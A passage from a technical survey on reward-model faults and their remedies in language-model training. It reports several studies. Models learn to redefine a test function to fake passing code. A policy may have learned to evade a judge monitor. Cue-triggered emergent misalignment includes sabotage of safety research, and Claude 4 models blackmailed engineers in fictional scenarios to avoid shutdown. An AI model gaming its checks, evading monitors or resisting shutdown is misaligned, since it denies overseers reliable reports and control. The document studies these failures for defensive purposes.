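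Random errors waste training time, but a long enough run can make up for it if J is positive and the policy remains stable, so they don't fit either description neatly. Varying the length of training therefore helps to tell random errors from exploitable ones. If the errors are random, the gap to a policy trained with an accurate checker should shrink as training continues, whereas if they are exploitable, it should grow once the policy has found the trigger.

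Developers who can't do a second training run can use a slower, more accurate checker to measure the faulty checker's error rates on the policy's responses at several checkpoints. With 400 wrong answers per checkpoint, an estimate of ρ+ near 5% has a standard error of about 1 point, so a steady rise would be noticeable. If ρ+ rises while the final accuracy stays normal, something is probably masking the error. If ρ+ stays flat, as in Zhang's experiment, the policy has not yet learned to exploit the checker, though these samples can miss a trigger that the policy has barely begun to use.

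## Corrections that move a bias instead of removing it

People who compare two answers pick the longer one somewhat more often, so reward models learn to overrate long answers and policies learn to write them. Developers often try to correct this bias, most simply by subtracting points for every extra word. But one error in a reward model can limit another, and removing the first then makes the second worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study corrections that shift a policy from one bias to another in this way.

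### Why a correction passes its own test

Suppose a developer wants to stop a reward model from favoring long answers. The developer lists a few measurable features, such as length and stated confidence, and scores the fixed responses of an audit distribution. A least-squares fit then splits the reward into parts:

reward = g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + remainder.

The coefficient g₁ estimates how much the reward model relies on length, so the corrected reward is the old one minus g₁ · length. To check the correction, the developer repeats the fit on the same responses. The coefficient for length is now exactly zero, and the one for confidence hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues show that both results follow from the algebra of least squares. They would be the same whatever the correction later did to a policy, so this test provides no evidence that the correction works.

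### A worked example with two features

Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. A negative correlation is plausible because less confident responses often include hedges, which add words. β is 1, and the reward is length plus confidence, so both weights are 1. Neither feature is related to quality.

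With a normal distribution and a linear reward, the KL-regularized optimum has the same spread as the reference policy but different means. At β = 1, each mean shifts by the feature's own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight:

length: 1 + (−0.5) · 1 = 0.5

confidence: 1 + (−0.5) · 1 = 0.5.

After the developer removes the length weight, the shifts are

length: 0 + (−0.5) · 1 = −0.5

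confidence: 1 + (−0.5) · 0 = 1.

Confidence now drifts twice as far, although its weight never changed. The old reward pushed the policy toward long responses, which tended to be hedged, so it held confidence down. The new reward doesn't depend on length, but the policy's answers become shorter than the reference policy's because confident answers tend to be short.

The training logs would show no sign of the problem, because the trained policy earns an average reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats both before and after the correction.

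The result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Shift in (length, confidence) with the original reward | Shift without the length weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1) |

If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the correction removes the drift in length but doesn't change the drift in confidence. If they are positively correlated, it reduces both drifts, but answers still get longer because confident answers tend to be long.

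A developer might instead fit the reward against length alone. With a correlation of −0.5, the slope is only 0.5, because longer responses tend to be less confident and so lose some of the reward for confidence. Subtracting half a point per unit of length leaves weights of 0.5 on length and 1 on confidence. After training, the policy's average length is unchanged, but its average confidence has risen by 0.75, which is 50% more than it would have risen without the correction. Checking only length would suggest that the correction had fully succeeded.

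The length bias can even mask the confidence bias in the four-cell comparison. Suppose a test penalizes the square of the shift in the policy's average confidence from the reference policy's. With the length weight in place, removing the confidence weight changes the shift from 0.5 to −0.5, so the penalty stays at 0.25. Without the length weight, the same repair changes the shift from 1 to 0 and the penalty from 1 to 0. The masking is a coincidence, like the display change in Claude Code, because nobody added the length bias as a safeguard.

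### What an audit distribution can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained to the optimum on the original reward with one trained to the optimum on the corrected reward. They classify the correction by the change in true quality and by off-target drift, a change in the average of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about quality once the prompt and the other listed features are known.

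| True quality | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to fit the correction. The researchers treat this sensitivity as a separate problem because a correction fitted to human ratings may fall in a different cell from one fitted to a language model's ratings.

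Their main theorem is that no score a benchmark could compute from the audit responses, including ranking accuracy and the fitted coefficients, can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

The proof uses a reward that adds up three features, here called length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length. On the audit distribution the three features are independent. The proof then considers four reference policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With β = 1, and 0.1 for a correlation that the proof leaves open, the results are:

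| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if a reference policy's long answers tend to be bad, and lowers it if they tend to be good. The audit responses, the two rewards and the true quality are the same in all four cases, so every benchmark score is also the same.

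The label "substitution" is too broad here. In the third row, the shift in confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, so the policy relies less on both spurious features, but under the taxonomy any change counts as redirection. Reversing the sign of the correlation makes the shift grow from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't affect the rest of the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the KL-regularized optimum and that rewards and features are bounded. It also assumes that no listed feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Real features meet the last condition only roughly, since a five-word answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not that audit scores are usually misleading.

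It relies on the audit responses coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, weighting each response by exp(reward/β) imitates the trained policy without training. This works only when the two policies are close. In the two-feature example with the corrected reward, 10,000 weighted responses are as informative as about 3,700 ordinary ones at β = 1 and about 180 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 they are practically useless, because the trained policy writes responses that the sample almost never contains.

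A second theorem gives measurements that are sufficient to identify the right category. The developer obtains one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then measures true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature under each policy. Because these quantities define the categories, the theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions. The hard parts are finding a good measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features.

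For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two reference policies of different lineages. They want developers to report length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because a smaller spread acts like a stronger KL penalty.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

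Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction during training. They used GRPO to train a small adapter on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with β = 0.02 and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the reward given by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with a leading score on RewardBench 2. They trained for 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

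| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right and wrong answers by confidence (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the stated confidence is uninformative.

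The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged. But with λ = 8, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly and was slightly more confident. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. The effects at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

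The evidence that the bias moved to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policies' more confident answers. They infer this from other work, including *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which reports that adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the accuracy of the tested reward models by 22.6% on average. A length penalty favors removing such phrases, so the explanation is plausible. A direct test would repeat the runs with a reward model whose scores do not depend on confidence. If accuracy still fell, confidence would not be the cause.

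The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the harm is uncertain, although the whole interval is below 0.56.

An end-to-end test would have caught this harm if it had included open-ended factual questions like those in TriviaQA. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error of an accuracy score is about 1.6 points, much smaller than the average drop of 15 points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked perfectly. Because the harm was visible in the finished model, the problem was a missing test rather than masking.

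A general test of sycophancy would have missed it too. After the user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty and 60% of the time at λ = 8. A separate analysis by Lamparth and colleagues gave some reason to expect a larger change. It covered 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, but the training experiment didn't test responses of this kind.

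According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a different side effect. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution, with too many refusals. The examples were qualitative, and nobody compared the number of refusals with an unpenalized policy's. If this was substitution, a test for overconfidence alone would not have revealed it.

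### Two published corrections under best-of-64 selection

More sophisticated corrections estimate the length bias instead of applying a fixed penalty per token. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length. For each response, it estimates the expected reward by giving the most weight to responses of similar length, then subtracts that estimate from the response's actual reward. Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for long answers and for short ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove each activation's component along that direction.

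Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses per prompt, and each reward model chose one, with and without the corrections. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation's average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

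The two correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose length doesn't affect how a reward model scores answers to the same question, but questions that need longer answers get higher scores, by 1 point per 100 words. The calibration subtracts 1 point per 100 words from every answer. This removes the pooled correlation, but now the shorter of two equally good answers to the same question scores higher.

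The table shows the correlations within prompts on AlpacaEval. It also shows the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the response chosen with the correction to the one chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate: calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
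| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, three of the reward models switched from favoring long answers to favoring short ones. The effects on quality were small and mixed, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On grade-school mathematics, calibration lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by the Allen AI model from 71.5% to 67.9% but changed the results of the other four models by less than one percentage point.

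Removing the length direction did better on four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method also produced the worst result in the table, a win rate of 46.2%, for a reward model whose correlation within prompts it had brought almost to zero. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short answers but still slightly improved its choices. So the correlation within prompts doesn't reliably predict quality either. The researchers did not measure off-target drift here, so the losses could come from substitution or overcorrection.

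Overcorrection can also happen while developers are building a reward model. Fein and colleagues had reward models score wrong answers, concise correct answers and wordy correct answers to mathematics problems. The old DeBERTa model favored wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, sometimes scored a wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

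### What thirty published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 experiment, not the original papers. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure off-target drift on a stated list of spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

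One of the twelve is ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and discarded the first before training a policy. According to the survey, the resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same length. This is good evidence that the method helps, but without measurements of confidence or sycophancy, the result could be a contaminated success, or even harmful substitution if the score didn't reflect the damage.

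The evidence of failure is sometimes disputed. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO. On a summarization task at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. They said the drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither analysis covers the variation between runs.

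The survey's standard is strict, and most of the 30 works appeared before anyone had proposed it, so a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. More usefully, the survey found that none of the works measured the confidence expressed in their policies' answers, even though reward models are known to score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging.

### Features missing from the list

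A developer can measure off-target drift only for features on the list, and some biases are hard to guess. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues later used in training. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. A policy could learn either habit while its length, confidence and sycophancy stayed normal.

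Correcting several biases together helps only with those on a list chosen in advance. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, start from a list of features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, estimate which ones most affect the rewards on a new dataset, and adjust the reward model's final layer accordingly. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 7 to 18 points on average. They also used one corrected reward model to train policies, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers less wordy and less sycophantic, with comparable quality. This evaluation is closer to the recommended measurement than most of the surveyed work, but the judge did not rate confidence.

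*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidate biases automatically by generating explanations for a reward model's choices between pairs of responses. The paper uses 50 pairs to look for systematic preferences in one reward model. Searching a fixed set of pairs can extend the list of candidates, but it may turn up biases that never appear in a policy and miss others that do.

Even for a listed feature, the average can hide a change. If a policy that is right half the time becomes 10 points more confident when it is wrong and 10 points less confident when it is right, its average confidence stays the same. Measuring confidence separately for right and wrong answers would reveal the problem.

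## Filters, monitors and safety training that leave the cause in place

Developers can deal with a faulty reward by throwing out the responses that exploit it, or by letting the model learn the bad behavior and trying to train it away later. Both approaches can produce good test results while the faulty reward stays in the pipeline.

Suppose a monitor removes 90% of the training episodes (single attempts at a task) that exploit a fault in the task. If 20% of episodes are exploits, then 80 legitimate episodes and 2 exploits remain out of every 100, so exploits make up 2.4% of the filtered data. That share rises to 13% if 60% of episodes are exploits, and to 47% if 90% are. A developer who inspects only the filtered data will badly underestimate how often the fault is exploited, and exploits will make up a larger share of that data as the policy gets better at exploiting the task, even if the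 monitor still catches 90% of them.

The number of episodes the monitor removed is more informative. If the monitor flags a share d of the exploits, a share f of the honest episodes and a share m of all episodes, the true share of exploits is (m − f)/(d − f). With d = 90%, f = 5% and m = 25%, about 24% of episodes are exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that developers can't tell from a training run's records which rewarded responses are correct, even if the records include every probability and gradient, so they need better tests or human review to estimate d and f.

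### Inaccurate monitors in reinforcement learning

In a 2025 open-source experiment, researchers measured how well such monitors work. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 programming problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. A loophole let the model define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one and could approve anything. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its responses. When trained without a monitor, it found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the final models exploited it in about 79% of test responses.

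The researchers then added monitors and used them in two ways. One was a penalty, which took as many points from a flagged response as a correct solution earns. The other was screening, which excluded flagged responses from training. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

A perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests, kept the hacking rate near 0% with the penalty and at 0.9% with screening. The models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. When they flipped enough of this monitor's labels to cut its accuracy to 90%, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalty runs learned to hack. One failure in three runs is too little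 evidence to say that the probe was better.

The weakest monitor was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It was only about 50% accurate during training, but it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, two of three runs learned to hack. Its main defect was flagging honest solutions, which led to worse programming.

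Across all the monitors, accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the final hacking rate. Accuracy did correlate with programming performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate could therefore conclude that a very poor monitor was good enough. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did, but it was less reliable, with hacking rising above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

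The researchers traced that penalty run to the size of the penalty. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points and a 90% chance of detection, a hack earned

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8 points on average.

An honest but wrong solution earned 0.5. Ignoring false alarms, an honest attempt at a problem that the policy solves with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p on average, so hacking earns more reward whenever p is below 10%, the rate at which the monitor misses hacks. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also punish falsely flagged solutions more.

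Screening failed differently, because when a monitor flagged most of the responses, few were left to train on and the hacks it had missed dominated the update. In one run with the judge, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. The model may have learned to evade the judge, much as policies learn to exploit a checker's errors. In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training.

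This experiment tests three of the four combinations needed to identify masking (loophole open or closed, with or without a monitor). Without a monitor, closing the loophole lowers the hacking rate from 79% to about 0%. With a perfect monitor, the rate is already near 0% while the loophole is open. The untested combination is a closed loophole with a monitor. Testing it would add little for a perfect monitor, which would have nothing to flag, but it would be worth doing for an inaccurate one to measure how much false alarms alone reduce performance.

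### Reasoning that passes a filter

A little hacking remained after screening with the perfect monitor because the monitor removed only successful hacks. Responses that redefined run_tests() but also solved the problem correctly stayed in the training data, and redefining the function became more common.

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a stronger version of this effect. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with one incorrect test, so the model could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt encouraged it to do so, and it did in 28% of its responses. The researchers then drew ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to filter out remaining hacks. They also checked the result by hand and found two or three more. The final dataset had 146 examples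 and no hacks.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples but left out the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before. When they kept the prompt in as a control, hacking declined. Both runs used the same filtered answers, so the difference came from removing the prompt.

The model probably learns to hack from the reasoning it wrote before each answer. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Removing the prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests unprompted, rather than in response to an instruction. Among other models, the data increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping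 it.

The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced almost as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model trained on hacks with the prompt may mostly learn to follow the prompt. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test the explanation better, and the researchers agree that this would be valuable. They found the effect in only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of that task, and they don't think the effect explains why leading models hack today.

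This is almost the reverse of masking, because the dataset passes its own test perfectly but the finished model gets worse. The remedy is to keep the prompt that produced the data, or to filter the reasoning as well as the answers, though the researchers tested only the first.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering the text more strictly doesn't always help either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the design. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*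 (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the original study's number data. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining numbers and names the teacher's favorite animal more often. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt, so the change can't come merely from training on numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that its size varies widely between traits and models. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of responses after training on the control data and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for him. But the same model became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on the corresponding numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers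 of a teacher with a preference for pandas from the control numbers. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, so a filter of that kind would have had almost no signal to detect.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses about favorite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt used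 in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

These results suggest several ways to avoid the effect, such as training all the weights or using a teacher from another model family. Nief and colleagues also cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who eliminated the effect by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. Changing the prompt is a less convincing remedy, because the preference is still in the student's weights and comes back with the original prompt. A developer who tests with a different prompt may wrongly conclude that the preference is gone.

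Data other than numbers can also carry traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, despite two language-model judges and a keyword filter. Only two of the five traits transferred strongly, and the paper tested only GPT-4.1 nano.

In reinforcement learning, there may be no teacher's text to filter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. Each model trained only on its own lists and their scores. Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They established a shift toward the judge's preferred animal in 17 of 48 settings, and the shift disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

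The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the model's choices hardly changed. However, Kim and Choi report that undesirable traits, such as a judge's liking for rude answers, also transferred to the model's answers. They detected no transfer from judges of another model family. The drawback of switching families is that policies may barely improve, as happened in experiments by Malik and colleagues when the reward model came from a different lineage.

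### Safety training that works in chat but not in agents

A developer who can't keep a bad trait out of training may try to remove it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let models learn to exploit faulty programming tasks, and the models became misaligned far beyond programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says the models sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behavior "emergent misalignment".

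The Anthropic researchers then applied ordinary safety training (RLHF on chat-like prompts). According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model acts through tools instead of just answering. A developer who ran only chat-like tests would have seen no remaining misalignment.

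Dubiński and colleagues show that a cue resembling the training data can be enough to bring such behavior back. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with hidden security flaws, mixed with harmless chat, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without the cue.

| Fine-tuning data | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
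| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Same | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | "Road trip" becomes "fishing trip" | 0% | 8.7% |

In earlier work, a GPT-4o model trained only on the insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a cue and 65% with one. Adding harmless data therefore reduced both rates, but misalignment without a cue, which standard tests measure, almost vanished, while much of the misalignment with a cue remained. Later training on harmless chats worked much better than mixing in harmless data. The rate with the cue was then 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

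These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who doesn't know what went wrong in training would have to guess the cues.

### Inoculation prompting and patched tasks

Inoculation prompting was the most successful remedy in the Anthropic study. Researchers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the task is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit the task, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

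Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit of inoculation with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models trained with an inoculation prompt learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. Patching the loopholes in the tasks also kept misalignment low. Jose and Stastny mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so the method's effect may depend on the model.

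Of these two remedies, only the patch repairs the fault. Inoculation leaves the task exploitable and doesn't stop the model from exploiting it, and the inoculation prompt can become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later tested the model on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if the responses came from another model. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own responses. Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering, and reasoning reduced the problem further in some of these experiments.

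Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tasks. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own hacks. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs for the other models. The belief tests had measured what the model said about hacking, which did not predict how learning to hack would affect it.

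### Training on the test

Safety training can also fail because it resembles the test too closely. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training: almost all of it had consisted of chats without tools, and in unfamiliar agentic situations the models fell back on what they had learned about AI from the internet, including science fiction.

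The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, with example responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Across three kinds of scenario (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

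But training on these scenarios did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios before its release and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

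A dataset that looked nothing like the test worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. With 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, this dataset matched the best result on the test and gave the best overall score for misaligned behavior in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

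Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the harmlessness training helped too, even though the model never needed the tools.

The success of these documents seems to conflict with the failure that Jose and Stastny found. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create new associations but are less effective at replacing existing ones, such as the link between hacking and bad character. In a further experiment, they used documents to link hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. The studies also differ in that Kutasov and colleagues did not train their models on exploitable tasks, and they explicitly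 don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack on them.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5

At OpenAI, a fault spread through several generations of models while the company dealt with its symptoms and causes at different times. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality.

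That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The instruction in its system prompt to use playful language explains part of the difference. OpenAI also compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

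Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's responses made this worse. Some rewarded responses that contained goblins became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. The evidence is good but indirect, since OpenAI describes no training run without the Nerdy reward. As with GPT-4o's thumbs signal, nobody was measuring this effect of a small reward that had a sensible purpose.

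OpenAI took four measures, and they work at different points:

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the reward that favored creature words | The original cause, in future training | Habits that existing models have already learned |
| Filtering creature words from training data | The path from one model to the next | Any related habits that use other words |
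| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | How often users see the habit | The model's weights |
| Adding an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | What GPT-5.5 writes in that tool | The model's weights |

Only the first two fix the problem at its source. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

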